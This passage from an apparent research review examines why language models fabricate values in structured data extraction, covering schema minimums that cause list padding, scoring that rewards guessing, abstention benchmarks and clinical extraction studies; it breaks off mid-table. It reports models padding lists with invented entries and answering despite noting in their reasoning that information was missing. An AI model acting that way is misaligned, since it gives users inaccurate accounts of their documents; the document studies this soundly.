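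**Re-asking.** Some software sends a failed reply back to the model. The Instructor library, for example, adds the validation error to the prompt and asks again, as described in *Retry Mechanisms*, part of its manual. Barali and Paudel imitated this by sending back, once, every readable list with fewer items than the minimum the model had been shown. The table gives over-counting among those lists when the document had fewer than k items.

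| Model | Before the retry | After the retry |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 10.0% | 69.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 11.2% | 44.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 14.0% | 78.3% |
| Ministral 3 14B | 21.5% | 81.6% |

Most of these lists had no extra items before the retry, so the retry mostly turned acceptable answers into padded ones. This is unsurprising, because the error message repeats the minimum, but a developer who saw only that validation succeeded would think the retry had worked. Nobody has tested an error message that also permits a shorter list.

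Developers can end up in this position without choosing it. Anthropic can enforce a minimum of only 0 or 1 items, and Amazon's Bedrock service has the same limit, according to AWS's *Get validated JSON results from models*. Most of Anthropic's helper libraries move unsupported constraints into the field's description, and some then check the reply against the original schema. With a library that does both, a minimum of three would appear in the description but would not be enforced while the model writes its reply, and a truthful list of one item would fail the check.

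Letting a model think before it answers did not reduce over-counting. When the minimum was shown, Qwen3.5-9B's over-counting rate rose from 43–47% to 81–83% across three runs. In about 88% of its padded outputs, a phrase search found a statement in the model's thinking that the document held too few items. Gemma's rate rose less, from 61.8% to 66.1%, and its average list length did not increase. Kimi K3's lists grew, but that test also changed the randomness of its output, so the thinking may not be the only cause.

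### Is padding only instruction following?

Barali and Paudel argue that when a schema requires three entries but the document holds fewer, the model should follow the prompt's instruction to "List all the requests" and return a short list. That instruction concerns the document in hand, whereas a developer writes a schema before seeing any document. A short list is also correct data, and a rule that put the minimum first would accept any filler, including invented entries. They accept in part the objection that the developer is at fault, since the model supplied the three entries the schema required. They also note that IFEval, a test of instruction following, rewards models for meeting similar minimums, such as using a keyword at least three times.

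They also point to their controls. A maximum didn't cause padding, and neither did a minimum when the document held enough items. Most models also shortened their lists when told that fewer entries were fine. This is good evidence that the minimum causes the padding, but it doesn't refute the objection, because a model only following instructions would behave in much the same way.

The scoring rules allowed a model to meet the minimum honestly by listing the true request and writing "none" twice. When the minimum was shown, the model could also have returned a short list with a note. Only 5.6% of outputs did either, while 55.4% were padded. The instruction explains why the models added entries, but it did not require them to make those entries look like real requests.

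### How often real schemas create this pressure

Barali and Paudel counted minimums in the 9,542 real-world schemas of JSONSchemaBench. Only 7.7% set a minimum of at least one on a list of strings or objects, and 0.3%, or 24 schemas, set a minimum of two or more. The tests with k = 3 and k = 5 therefore represent a rare kind of schema. The common case is a minimum of one on a document with nothing to list, where showing the minimum added 7.4 points and enforcing it added 47.5. It is unknown how often real documents fall short of a minimum, because the researchers fixed the number of documents for each true count.

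Every entry in the experiment was also a single string. An invoice's line items are usually records with a description, quantity and price, so a model that padded such a list might have to fill several fields for each item it invented. That could produce more fabricated values and fewer copied ones, but the experiment didn't test this.

The largest gap is the lack of closed models, which handle much commercial extraction. Evidence about them is mixed. In PhantomFill, GPT-5.5 rarely invented entries for the list of complaints, but the GPT and Claude models in Yang's test followed a false count closely. Six of the eight conditions need no control over decoding, so a developer can run them on any commercial model.

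## Why does a model guess when it may leave the field empty?

A minimum list length or an enum without an escape value pushes a model to make something up. But models also invent values when the schema lets them return null, as all five open-weight models did in PhantomFill's constrained run. One explanation is that training and benchmarks reward guesses over blanks. Another is that the model fills the field with something it learned in training, and a third is that it doesn't detect that the value is missing.

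These explanations could all be true at once. A model might guess because training rewarded guessing, and take the guess from patterns in its training data. Most of the evidence comes from question answering, where a model abstains by saying "I don't know" instead of returning null.

### Do scores reward guessing?

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that they do, and give a short proof. For a given question, let R be the set of plausible responses, some of which abstain. A grader g is binary if it gives every response either 0 or 1 and gives every abstention 0. The model doesn't know the right answer, so its beliefs amount to a probability distribution over possible graders. The expected score of a response r is then the chance that r is right:

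E[g(r)] = Pr(g(r) = 1).

An abstention always has an expected score of zero. Every possible grader gives a 1 to at least one response, so some response has an expected score above zero. Abstaining is therefore never the best response, however unsure the model is. The proof depends only on the scoring rule, so it also applies to a model that can search for documents. If the search finds nothing useful, a guess still scores better on average than a blank.

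Kalai and colleagues then checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but under its rubric "I don't know" might still score lower than a fair answer that contains made-up information.

They propose stating a confidence target, t, in each question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If a guess has probability p of being right, its expected score is

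p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t),

which is positive only when p is greater than t. With a target of 75%, a mistake costs 3 points. *I-CALM* (2026) applies the same idea outside benchmarks, by stating the payoffs in the prompt of a model that is already in use.

The proof applies only partly to extraction, because it assumes that abstaining always scores zero. Null is the right answer for an absent field, so guessing doesn't always score better on a benchmark that gives credit for correct nulls, such as the *ExtractBench* of July 2026. The proof applies fully to tests in which every gold answer is a value, such as the Structured Output Benchmark. F1 is an intermediate case, because a guess raises the score only if its chance of being right exceeds half the current score.

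### A test with four commercial models

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the paper, adds an experiment. Four models answered the 4,326 factual questions in the SimpleQA benchmark, with and without a consistency check. For the check, the model answered each question twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they didn't.

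The table shows the results when the questions did not mention scoring. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones.

| Model | Accuracy, no check | Accuracy, with check | Net score, no check | Net score, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 43 | 52 |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 5 | 28 |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 2 | 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 7 | 14 |

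The check improved every net score but lowered every accuracy score, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. The conflict disappeared when the question stated the scoring rule. When the rule had no penalty for errors, the check picked the better of the two answers instead of abstaining, and accuracy rose slightly for all four models. When the rule deducted a point for a wrong answer, the check again raised all four net scores.

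This shows that a common measure penalizes caution, but not that models guess because of it. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers use such scores to choose data, architectures and algorithms, which is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it. The table also gives some reason for doubt. Claude Opus 4.5 left about 33% of the questions unanswered (100% minus its right and wrong answers), compared with about 7% for GPT-5 and 1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Their developers face the same public benchmarks, so something else in the training must account for much of the difference.

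Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy rose from 37% to 46% when the question included an instruction to always give a best guess. If the model answered every question as instructed, its share of wrong answers rose from about 30% to 54%. Guessing involves the same tradeoff in extraction, where it raises recall and lowers precision.

Stating a penalty also made the models abstain more, so they can adjust how readily they guess, but they didn't adjust enough. When a wrong answer lost 3 or 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the check and would have done better by never answering. Either they overestimated their chance of being right, or they tended to answer despite the stated rule.

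The habit of guessing may come from human feedback as well as from benchmarks. Developers train models on people's judgments of their replies, and *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that people often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. Someone comparing two extracted records might likewise prefer the one with no gaps, unless they checked it against the document.

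*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) lists another explanation, based on a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can avoid hallucinating on every input. Kalai and colleagues reply that a program could answer a fixed set of questions from a database and say "I don't know" to everything else. Their reply is especially strong for extraction, because a model needs no knowledge beyond the document to return a correct null.

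### Does the model fill the gap from its training?

Pretraining, the first stage of a model's training, teaches it to predict text. Kalai and colleagues show that this produces errors even if the training text contains none. In a simplified setting with facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, the hallucination rate after pretraining is at least roughly the share of training facts that appear only once. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training can change this by teaching the model to abstain.

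When a document lacks a value, a model could fill the field using two kinds of knowledge from training. It might recall a specific fact, such as the city where a named company has its headquarters, or apply a general pattern, such as the thirty days that many invoices allow for payment. Researchers can partly separate the two by replacing the real names in a document with invented ones, which keeps the model from recalling most specific facts but still lets it apply general patterns.

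Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) built *MemoReason* from the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous topics. They wrote 12 questions for each article and made ten fictitious versions of each, replacing people, places, dates and numbers while keeping the logic of the text. Some questions asked for information that the article didn't contain, so the right response was to refuse. Glockner and colleagues (2025) took a related approach in *NeoQA*, a question-answering benchmark based on generated news events.

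If models fill gaps by recalling facts, they should refuse more often when the names are fictitious, because they have nothing to recall. Tighidet and colleagues see a hint of this in their results, but it is very weak and not statistically significant. On unanswerable questions that called for reasoning, four of the nine models did better with fictitious names and five did worse. The largest change was a drop of 5.5 percentage points for Olmo 3 7B Think, the opposite of the expected effect. On simpler questions that asked only for a stated detail, six models did better and three did worse.

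Familiar names did help when the article contained the answer. Replacing them lowered accuracy on reasoning questions by 6.5 to 8.1 points in all nine models. But the models rarely gave the real-world answer by mistake. Among their wrong answers to reasoning questions about fictitious articles, only 1.0% to 3.2% matched the fact in the original article.

That result doesn't rule out recall on ordinary documents, because a model may not connect a fictitious space program with Apollo. *When the Text Is Silent* found that real names can have a stronger effect when models label texts about known entities. In MemoReason, accuracy fell as the share of replaced names and numbers rose towards half, then partly recovered when all of them were fictitious. Tighidet and colleagues attribute the dip to conflict between the altered text and the model's memorized information about names it still recognizes.

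General patterns can explain the guesses in PhantomFill, but specific recall can't, because the posts and support tickets were synthetic. A model can guess that opinion is "mixed" without remembering a particular post, or that customers pay by bank transfer without remembering a particular joiner.

Such guesses can be right surprisingly often. *DeclineCraft* (2026) tested models on questions about web pages that appeared after their training data ended. Without access to the pages, GPT-OSS 120B had the highest accuracy of any model, 19.8%. It attempted most of the questions and evidently got some right without having learned the answers from those pages. An extraction model could likewise raise its recall by guessing values it failed to find.

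Patterns learned from one type of document could cause particular trouble when a model moves to another. *Data extraction methods for systematic review (semi)automation* (Schmidt, Finnerty Mutlu and colleagues, 2025) covers 117 publications on automatic data extraction from medical studies. Of these, 112 developed classifiers for randomized controlled trials, in which researchers assign patients to treatments by chance. A language model tuned on trials would learn that papers normally report a method of randomization. Given an observational study, which has no randomization, it might supply a method anyway.

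This prediction from the explanation may be hard to check against published results. Schmidt and colleagues found that as researchers turned to large language models, they tended to report results less well, especially quantitative ones such as recall.

### Does the model fail to detect that the value is missing?

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest test of abstention, covering 20 models and 20 datasets. More than 35,000 of its questions had no proper answer. Some of these rested on a false premise, some had no known answer, and some came with a text that lacked a necessary detail. The main measure was the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstained. If each question were an absent field, this share would equal one minus the fabrication rate.

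Results ranged from nearly perfect on a set of questions about unknowable things to nearly zero on MediQ, a set of medical questions from which the researchers had removed all information about the patient. Across Llama models with 8 billion to 405 billion parameters, size had almost no effect on the average result. Another model judged whether each response was an abstention, and its judgments matched human labels 88% of the time, so small differences between models mean little.

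Training a model to reason before it answers can make it abstain less often, even though reasoning gives it more opportunity to discover that something is missing. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from and found that abstention fell by an average of 24%. It fell even on mathematics and science questions, the focus of reasoning training. Letting one of the models, s1.1, reason for longer improved its accuracy, but its abstention stayed flat on one set of mathematics problems and fell on another. Varying the reasoning effort of OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results.

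The reasoning models often invented the missing information. They also expressed more doubt in their reasoning than in their final answers, which suggests that they sometimes noticed the information was missing and answered anyway. But doubt in the reasoning isn't a reliable sign that a model noticed missing information. When Kirichenko and colleagues counted such doubt as abstention, precision fell, because the models also expressed doubt about questions they could answer. Precision fell more for models such as s1.1, whose training encourages them to write "Wait" and criticize their own work.

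Kirichenko and colleagues also tested Tülu 3, a family of models whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. The first stage used example answers, the second used preferences between answers, and the third rewarded answers that a program verified as correct. Abstention generally improved over the first two stages and declined after the third. This is the most direct evidence that rewarding correct answers makes a model guess more.

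The pattern was different for questions whose text lacked a necessary detail, the category closest to an absent field. Abstention on these questions dropped sharply in the first stage, before training rewarded correct answers. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that the example answers covered too few questions of this kind. A model may therefore guess because it has seen few examples where a blank was correct, even if it was never rewarded for guessing.

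### What newer models have shown

The effect of reasoning training also appeared in later tests. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) compared seven reasoning models with their ordinary versions on two benchmarks. The reasoning models had a larger gap between how well they answered and how well they abstained. They also wrote at least as much reasoning for unanswerable questions as for answerable ones, so their guessing wasn't due to shorter reasoning.

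Models that read images have the same problem. In *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), three such models almost never abstained under standard prompts, including on questions about documents. A prompt that strongly encouraged abstention substantially raised their scores on unanswerable questions, though no model working alone exceeded 75.7% under any prompt. The models must therefore have some ability to detect missing information, unless the prompt just made them abstain more on every question.

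Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked for this ability inside ten open-weight models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Just before a model writes its first token, it assigns every possible token a score, z. The researchers took the highest-scoring token that would begin an answer and the highest-scoring one that would begin an abstention, and calculated

Δ = z(answer) − z(abstention).

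A positive Δ means the model leans towards answering, and the sign of Δ matched what the model then did 97.6% of the time.

On average, a randomly chosen answerable question had a higher Δ than a randomly chosen unanswerable one in 81% of comparisons, compared with 50% by chance. The models therefore contained some information about which questions they could answer. But Δ was still zero or higher for 27% of the unanswerable questions, from 11% for Qwen 3.5 9B to 41% for Gemma 3 4B.

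Nguyen and colleagues traced the choice to answer or abstain to a small group of components, typically about 5% of those in the model. Components in earlier layers made an answer more likely, and components in later layers made it less likely, but often not by enough to change the result. They also trained a small classifier on the activity of these components. It chose correctly between answering and abstaining 12.2 percentage points more often than Δ did, and made fewer unnecessary abstentions. The components' activity therefore contained useful information that the models' choices didn't reflect. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reached a similar conclusion about reasoning models, whose internal activity indicated that a problem was unsolvable even though their answers didn't.

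Because these figures are averages, a model may still guess in some cases without detecting that the value is missing. The weakest separation, 64%, was for Llama 3.2 3B on SQuAD 2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer in the passage. That test resembles extraction more closely than general-knowledge questions do, so a small model may often fail to detect that a field's value is missing.

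### Which explanation fits extraction best?

Failure to detect missing values can't by itself explain why some models behave differently when only the answer format changes. GPT-5.5 reported in prose that the reactions were missing but invented them in required fields. Qwen3.5-9B often noted in its reasoning that a document held too few items, then padded the list anyway. The schema required an answer in both cases, so Gemma 4 e4B is a better test of guessing when null is allowed. It fabricated less often in prose than in JSON with escape values, so it could sometimes detect a missing value but was less likely to report it in JSON.

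Prompts that reduce guessing are also evidence, though weaker, against the explanation that models guess only because they fail to detect that a value is missing. When coaching stopped Claude Haiku 4.5 from inventing values in *PEN-STACK*, the prompt may have made the model more willing to abstain, or it may have directed the model's attention to the missing evidence. Failure to detect missing values remains a reasonable explanation for models that fabricate in every format, such as Llama 3.2 3B in PhantomFill.

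A learned tendency to answer fits more of the evidence. It would explain why models express doubt and then give a definite value, and why a stated penalty makes them more cautious. There is weaker evidence about where the tendency comes from. Tülu's last training stage suggests that it comes from rewards for correct answers, while its first stage suggests that it comes from a shortage of examples with missing information. Knowledge from training mainly explains which value the model chooses once it guesses, and general patterns explain more of the known cases than memories of particular facts do.

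How far this applies to extraction depends on the test. SimpleQA supplies no document, so a wrong answer is a failure of memory, and its error rates are weak evidence about extraction from documents such as invoices. SQuAD 2.0, MemoReason's unanswerable questions and the document questions in *Knowing When Not to Answer* are closer to extraction, because the model has a source and must detect that the answer is missing from it. AbstentionBench mixes both kinds of test, so its 24% average can't be used to estimate how much reasoning training would raise the fabrication rate on forms.

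Even in tests that more closely resemble extraction, the model usually answers one question at a time. An extraction model fills many fields in one reply, and most of them have values in the source, so filling those could make it more likely to fill the next one too. But a nullable field makes it easier to abstain, because the model can write null instead of composing a refusal.

The two kinds of reply also differ in what they can express. On unanswerable questions in *DeclineCraft*, models rejected the question's premise in 32.4% of responses without documents, but in only 13.8% after a single document search. A null value doesn't show whether the invoice fails to mention a due date or has no due date, for example because the customer has already paid.

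## How common is high recall with low precision on real documents?

High recall with low precision occurs on real documents, but only for some fields and models. In the medical studies that allow a comparison, average precision and recall across all fields are usually within about five points of each other. Other studies found mostly omissions. None of the studies gives a fabrication rate for absent fields, although one hospital study reports enough detail to calculate one.

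### Anesthetics in animal studies

The clearest case comes from two drug companies, Bayer and Roche, which hold large archives of reports on animal safety tests. Vieira-Vieira, Schneider Chernov and colleagues (2026), in *From archive to resource*, tested whether language models could recover details such as the animals' supplier, diet and anesthetic. Roche used GPT-4.1 to extract ten fields from 202 reports and compared the results with experts' answers. Precision and recall were both 100% for the name and location of the test facility, but not for the two anesthetic fields:

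| Field | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Anesthetic before blood collection | 73% | 100% |
| Anesthetic before death | 72% | 99% |

The model repeatedly produced wrong-context values by confusing anesthetics with the drugs used to kill the animals, because some reports listed both without distinguishing them. For the supplier field, it extracted "Mauritius" from "Mauritian cynomolgus monkeys".

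The recall figures are inflated because both companies counted a false negative only when the system returned nothing for a field that had a reference value. They counted a wrong value as a false positive, which lowers precision but not recall. Their recall is therefore C / (C + O) instead of the usual C / (C + W + O), and a system that fills every field scores 100% however many of its values are wrong. Under this formula, System B's recall in the invented test would rise from 93.3% to 100%.

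Roche's 100% recall therefore shows only that the model never left the field empty when there was an answer. Under the usual formula, recall would be 100% if all the false positives were values for absent fields, and 73% if they were all wrong values for fields with an answer. The study combines the two kinds of error, so these scores can't be used to calculate a fabrication rate.

Bayer used GPT-5.4 to extract 44 fields from 205 reports and told it to return null for anything the text didn't support. Average precision was 96.2% and average recall 95.8%, but these averages don't describe the model alone, because Bayer merged the model's values with its existing database for 28 of the fields. The two fields with the most striking results used only the model's values. Many reports omit the anesthetic, and the model over-filled that field, with 32.5% precision and 55.7% recall. It left the supplier's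 country mostly blank, with 93.4% precision and 35.5% recall.

Bayer prompted the model to assume that a rat was Wistar and a dog was a beagle if the report didn't name the strain. Bayer's experts sometimes took reference values from other company records, so such a guess can count as correct even if the report doesn't support it.

### Yes-or-no questions about patients

*Benchmarking large language models for clinical data extraction from Portuguese medical notes* (De Jesus, Figueiredo and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on the records of 155 cardiology patients and 174 infectious-disease patients at a Brazilian hospital. For each group, the models had to classify whether 14 conditions or symptoms were present.

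LLaMA 8B had the highest average recall for cardiology, at 96%, but its balanced accuracy was only 76%. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and specificity, which is the share of patients without a condition whom the model marks as not having it. LLaMA's average specificity was therefore 2 × 76% − 96%, or 56%. On average, it reported a condition in 44% of the patients who, according to the reference, didn't have it.

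Qwen-32B had a balanced accuracy of 89%. Its recall was no higher than LLaMA's, so its specificity must have been at least 82%, and LLaMA must have produced more than twice as many false alarms as Qwen-32B.

The effect on precision depends on how common a condition is. If a share π of patients have it, LLaMA's average rates give

precision = 0.96π / (0.96π + 0.44(1 − π)).

Precision is 69% for a condition that half the patients have, but 35% for one that a fifth of them have. The model behaves the same way in both cases, but more patients lack the rarer condition, so the model has more chances to raise a false alarm.

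The reference marks a condition as absent both when the notes rule it out and when they don't mention it, so the 44% is not a fabrication rate. The reference also accepts inferences. In one case, the notes say the patient denies having diabetes but record regular use of metformin, a diabetes drug, and a blood test result consistent with the disease. The researchers counted "diabetes" as the correct answer.

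### Values where the reference has none

In *Cutting chart-review time and improving database accuracy in inflammatory bowel disease*, Neuse, Janssen and colleagues (2026) tested two open-weight models on the charts of 38 patients, who had a median of 279 notes each. In 13 of 1,063 cases (1.2%), Google's MedGemma 3 returned a value where the reference had none.

However, the 1,063 cases are every possible combination of a variable and a value, not just the absent fields. The study doesn't say how many fields were absent. The fabrication rate would be 2.6% if there were 500 and 13% if there were 100.

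MedGemma's average precision was 63.7% and its average recall 59.3%. Both averages include zeros for three variables, such as the location of Crohn's disease, for which the model returned nothing even though the reference had values. Zero is a fair score for recall in these cases, but precision is undefined when a model returns no values. Over the other nine variables, precision averaged 84.9% and recall 79.1%, so MedGemma's main problem was leaving values out.

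Meta's Llama 3.3 was less accurate than MedGemma on the same charts, and its errors on some variables were closer to the pattern of high recall with low precision. For whether a patient had had their appendix removed, Llama had 58.3% precision and 78.6% recall, compared with 88% and 99% for MedGemma. For a family history of Crohn's disease, Llama had 34.7% precision and 56.7% recall, compared with 70% and 72% for MedGemma.

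### A hospital study that separates the errors

*Leveraging large language models to populate structured clinical case report forms* (Nachbar, Yi and colleagues, 2026) has the most useful breakdown. The researchers used Llama 3.1 8B to extract up to 61 fields per patient from German notes on 100 men with prostate cancer, and compared the results with a research database that hospital staff had filled in. The prompt gave the model a default answer for anything it couldn't find. The researchers developed the prompt on the first 90 patients and tested it on the last ten.

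| Database entry | Model returns | First 90 patients | Last 10 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| A value | The same value | 75.2% | 79.0% |
| A value | A different value | 8.1% | 8.6% |
| A value | The default | 1.5% | 2.0% |
| "Unknown" | The default | 8.4% | 4.8% |
| "Unknown" | A value | 2.1% | 3.0% |
| Blank | A value | 4.7% | 2.5% |

These figures give a precision of 83.5% and a recall of 88.7% for the first 90 patients, and a precision of 84.9% and a recall of 88.2% for the last ten. This is a mild form of the pattern, since recall is only 5.2 and 3.3 percentage points higher than precision.

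The fabrication rate is much higher than you would infer from those scores. Where the database said "Unknown", the model supplied a value 20% of the time for the first 90 patients (2.1 out of 10.5) and 38% of the time for the last ten (3.0 out of 7.8). Few fields were marked "Unknown", so these errors hardly affect precision. These rates exclude entries that were blank in the database, because the table has no row for blanks that the model also left unfilled.

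Many of those blanks were mistakes in the database. Nachbar and colleagues checked one field in detail, the date of a patient's first ECOG score, which rates how well someone manages daily life. The model had returned a date for 24 patients whose database entry was blank, and the notes contained the score for 23 of them.

But the model's dates weren't all correct:

- 14 matched the date in the notes.
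- Eight were wrong, although the notes contained the right date.
- One was 1 January 1901, the default for a missing date.
- One was for the patient whose notes contained no score.

Someone who trusted the database would have counted 24 dates as invented, while someone who knew only that the scores existed might have counted 23 successes.

A medical physicist checked the reference for the last ten patients before the test and found that about 7.5% of the original entries needed correction. The 38% fabrication rate for these patients is therefore less likely to come from gaps in the database, although it is based on few fields.

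Such gaps are likely wherever people have to search long records. In a separate part of the study by Neuse and colleagues, three doctors and a medical student reviewed charts by hand, and 68% of their answers matched the reference. When they corrected a model's output instead, 89% of their answers matched.

### Low precision for HER2

*Large Language Model Framework for Structured Biomarker Extraction* (Jain, Annambhotla and colleagues, 2026) tested four small commercial models on 532 pathology reports. When the prompt contained no examples, GPT-4o mini's precision was only 56% to 60% for HER2, a protein that helps doctors choose a treatment for breast cancer.

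Recall was low too, so this isn't a case of high recall with low precision. The model's F1 for HER2 ranged from 51% to 57%, depending on the prompt. F1 normally lies between precision and recall, so recall was probably no higher than about 57%. Averaged over all fields, each of the four models had slightly higher precision than recall.

The low precision may reflect how the scores were averaged rather than many false values. With a prompt that asked for evidence step by step, the model's accuracy for HER2 was about 94% to 97%, but its F1 was only 57%. The researchers probably calculated a score for each possible answer (positive, negative, equivocal and not reported) and averaged the four, so a few mistakes on a rare answer such as "equivocal" would lower the average sharply.

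The study also counts software errors and skipped reports as "not reported". If the report didn't give the HER2 status, a crash would count as a correct answer. Jain and colleagues say they did not measure hallucination directly.

They then used the extracted values to identify triple-negative breast cancer, which requires negative results for HER2 and two hormone receptors. The best combination of model and prompt found 45 of the 53 cases and raised two false alarms, for a precision of 95.7% and a recall of 84.9%. A single wrong or missing result is enough for a case to be missed, which may be why missed cases outnumbered false alarms.

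### Scientific papers, together and one by one

How a developer feeds documents to a model can change which error dominates. In *Diagnosing the Limits of Large Language Models for Structured Scientific Evidence Extraction*, Tan, D'Souza and Auer (2026) gave five models 52 papers from five research areas. In one setup, each model received all nine to eleven papers from an area in one long prompt. In the other, it read each paper separately and then combined the results.

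The table gives precision and recall for lists of the papers' statistical methods, variables and relationships between variables.

| Model | Together: precision / recall | One by one: precision / recall |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 69.7% / 49.6% | 65.6% / 71.2% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 50.4% / 42.1% | 60.5% / 62.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 52.3% / 59.8% | 60.5% / 72.5% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 45.1% / 39.9% | 61.7% / 57.5% |
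| Qwen3.5-9B | 50.9% / 39.1% | 61.0% / 51.2% |

Gemma and MiniMax had lower recall than precision when given the papers together, but higher recall than precision when given them one by one. GPT-5.4 had higher recall than precision in both setups, and the two Qwen models had higher precision than recall in both.

With shorter prompts, Gemma gained 21.6 points of recall and lost only 4.1 points of precision, and the other four models improved on both measures. The shorter prompts seem to have helped the models find more of what was there, with some extra errors in Gemma's case, so the change doesn't mean that they began to guess. A developer who looked only at the gap between precision and recall might reject the better setup.

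In both setups, the models gave exactly the right answer only 2% to 3% of the time when they had to count the methods or variables, or list the strongest relationships. One extra or missing item is enough to make a count wrong.

One person wrote all the reference answers, so the exact scores are less certain than the differences between setups. The study doesn't give a fabrication rate.

### Web pages

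Brach and colleagues hand-checked 100 records from ScrapeGraphAI-100k that GPT-5-nano had extracted from web pages. Three of the researchers compared every value with the page. All 100 records fitted their schemas, but the checkers edited 77 of them. They changed 272 of the 858 values, added 23 and removed 44.

The checkers removed almost twice as many values as they added, which suggests the model over-filled more than it omitted. But 44 out of 858 isn't a fabrication rate, because the study doesn't report how many fields had no value in the source. The 272 changes may also include unsupported values that the checkers replaced with null, as instructed, along with paraphrases and wrong values. Because the checkers started from the model's answers, they may have accepted some that they wouldn't have written themselves.

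In a larger set, Brach and colleagues compared GPT-5-nano's records with the ones that ScrapeGraphAI's users had originally received from other models. Of the values in fields that both records shared, 74.4% differed. In 15.3% of those differences, GPT-5-nano had filled a field that the original left empty, and in 13.8% it had left empty a field that the original filled. So in about 22% of the shared fields, one record had a value and the other didn't, and GPT-5-nano filled only slightly more of these fields than the other models did. Nobody checked which record was right in this larger set.

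### Systems that leave values out

Some systems have the opposite problem. *ScheMatiQ* (2026) describes a tool that turns a research question and a set of documents into a table. The tool may fill a cell only if the text clearly supports the value, and it must show the supporting passage. The researchers tested it with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on 89 US court decisions about immigration and 96 biology papers, and compared the results with databases that people had compiled.

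| Field | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Court level | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Date of decision | 97.2% | 97.0% |
| Judge's vote | 99.2% | 91.6% |
| Protein's export receptor | 97.4% | 90.7% |
| Detection method | 98.4% | 75.9% |
| Source organism | 70.9% | 64.8% |

A court decision may not state a judge's vote directly, so the model had to infer whether the judge agreed with the outcome. When it couldn't, it usually left the cell empty. Many of the errors for source organism were only differences in naming, such as "Mouse" instead of *Mus musculus*.

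These scores cover only the judges and proteins that the researchers could match to the human databases. The tool found 97.5% of the judges in the legal database, but only 82% of the judges it listed were in that database. So it listed too many judges while leaving some of their votes blank. The 99.2% precision for votes excludes votes it gave to unmatched judges.

The legal database was also an imperfect reference. Most disagreements about dates came from mistakes in the database, including a decision dated 3035. It listed all nine justices for every Supreme Court decision, even when the text didn't name them all, so the researchers sensibly didn't count the unnamed justices as omissions.

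Omissions were also the main error in an earlier generation of template-filling systems. For *MULTIMUC*, Gantt, Behzad and colleagues (2024) translated the news reports from MUC-4 into five languages and used them to test GTT, a 2021 system built on the small language model BERT. Missing values made up most of GTT's errors in every language, partly because it often overlooked whole incidents. False values and false incidents were less common. Gantt and colleagues say this agrees with an earlier analysis of the English reports.

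GTT fills a template by selecting words from the document, so it can choose the wrong words but can't invent new ones. That limit doesn't explain why it omitted so much, since the rule-based systems of 1992 over-filled the same kind of template. Gantt and colleagues also tested ChatGPT, which scored lower than GTT, but they don't break down its errors.

### What the pattern depends on

Precision falls most when many fields are absent from the source, as the calculation for LLaMA 8B shows. Bayer's results are consistent with this. Its second set of 39 reports had a much larger share of studies done outside the formal laboratory rules, and such studies tend to record less. On the 28 fields that were also in Bayer's database, average recall was almost the same as in the first set (99.1% against 99.8%), but precision fell from 97.9% to 95.1%. Vieira-Vieira and colleagues think missing values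 in the reports or the reference caused the drop. Fields with a fixed place and standard wording, such as the name of a test facility, cause few errors.

Schema instructions to assume a usual value encourage guessing, while ScheMatiQ's evidence requirement encourages blanks. But these studies also differ in their documents and models, and none changed only the schema. PhantomFill is better evidence of the schema's effect, even though its documents were synthetic.

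Long inputs tend to cause omissions, both in Tan's study and in the July *ExtractBench*, where most systems stopped early on long lists. Splitting the input raises recall, but false values can then be the larger problem.

MedGemma and Llama made different kinds of errors on the same charts, and a larger model doesn't always leave more fields blank. When Nachbar and colleagues replaced Llama 3.1 8B with the 70B version, the larger model filled more of the fields that were blank in the database. Agreement with the database fell from 83.6% to 82.2% for the first 90 patients, and from 83.8% to 80% for the last ten. Some of the extra values may have been correct, since the database had gaps.

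A scoring formula that leaves wrong values out of recall, like the one Bayer and Roche used, can produce high recall with low precision by itself. The standard for a match also affects scores. Tan and colleagues scored the same model answers, which paired a study's population with its size or location, under three standards. The average F1 was 20.7% when only exact matches counted, 42.7% when answers could contain extra detail, and 71.3% when they could also leave some out.

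## Are the wrong values invented, or copied from the wrong place?

On long documents, most wrong values are copied from the wrong place. In an audit of values that language models extracted from reports on computer attacks, about two-thirds were text from the report about something other than the attack in question, and only about 1% had no support in the report. Models invent many more values when the input contains nothing plausible to copy.

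Invented values and copied values need different checks. Searching the Leeds invoice for the extracted date would expose an invented due date, but not an issue date copied into the due-date field. *SHAM-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of hallucinations in several kinds of task, similarly distinguishes unsupported details from misattribution, where plausible information is attached to the wrong source, entity or status.

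### An audit of threat reports

Security companies publish long reports on cyberattacks, and analysts want to know which group was responsible, which software vulnerabilities it exploited and which techniques it used. *From Unreliable to Usable* (Qian, 2026) tested how well models extract these three things from 315 reports covering 354 attack campaigns. It focused on two low-cost models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash, and used OpenAI's more capable GPT-6.1-Sol as a control. The table shows the low-cost models' results on the 93 test reports.

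| Field | DeepSeek: precision / recall | GLM: precision / recall |
|---|---|---|
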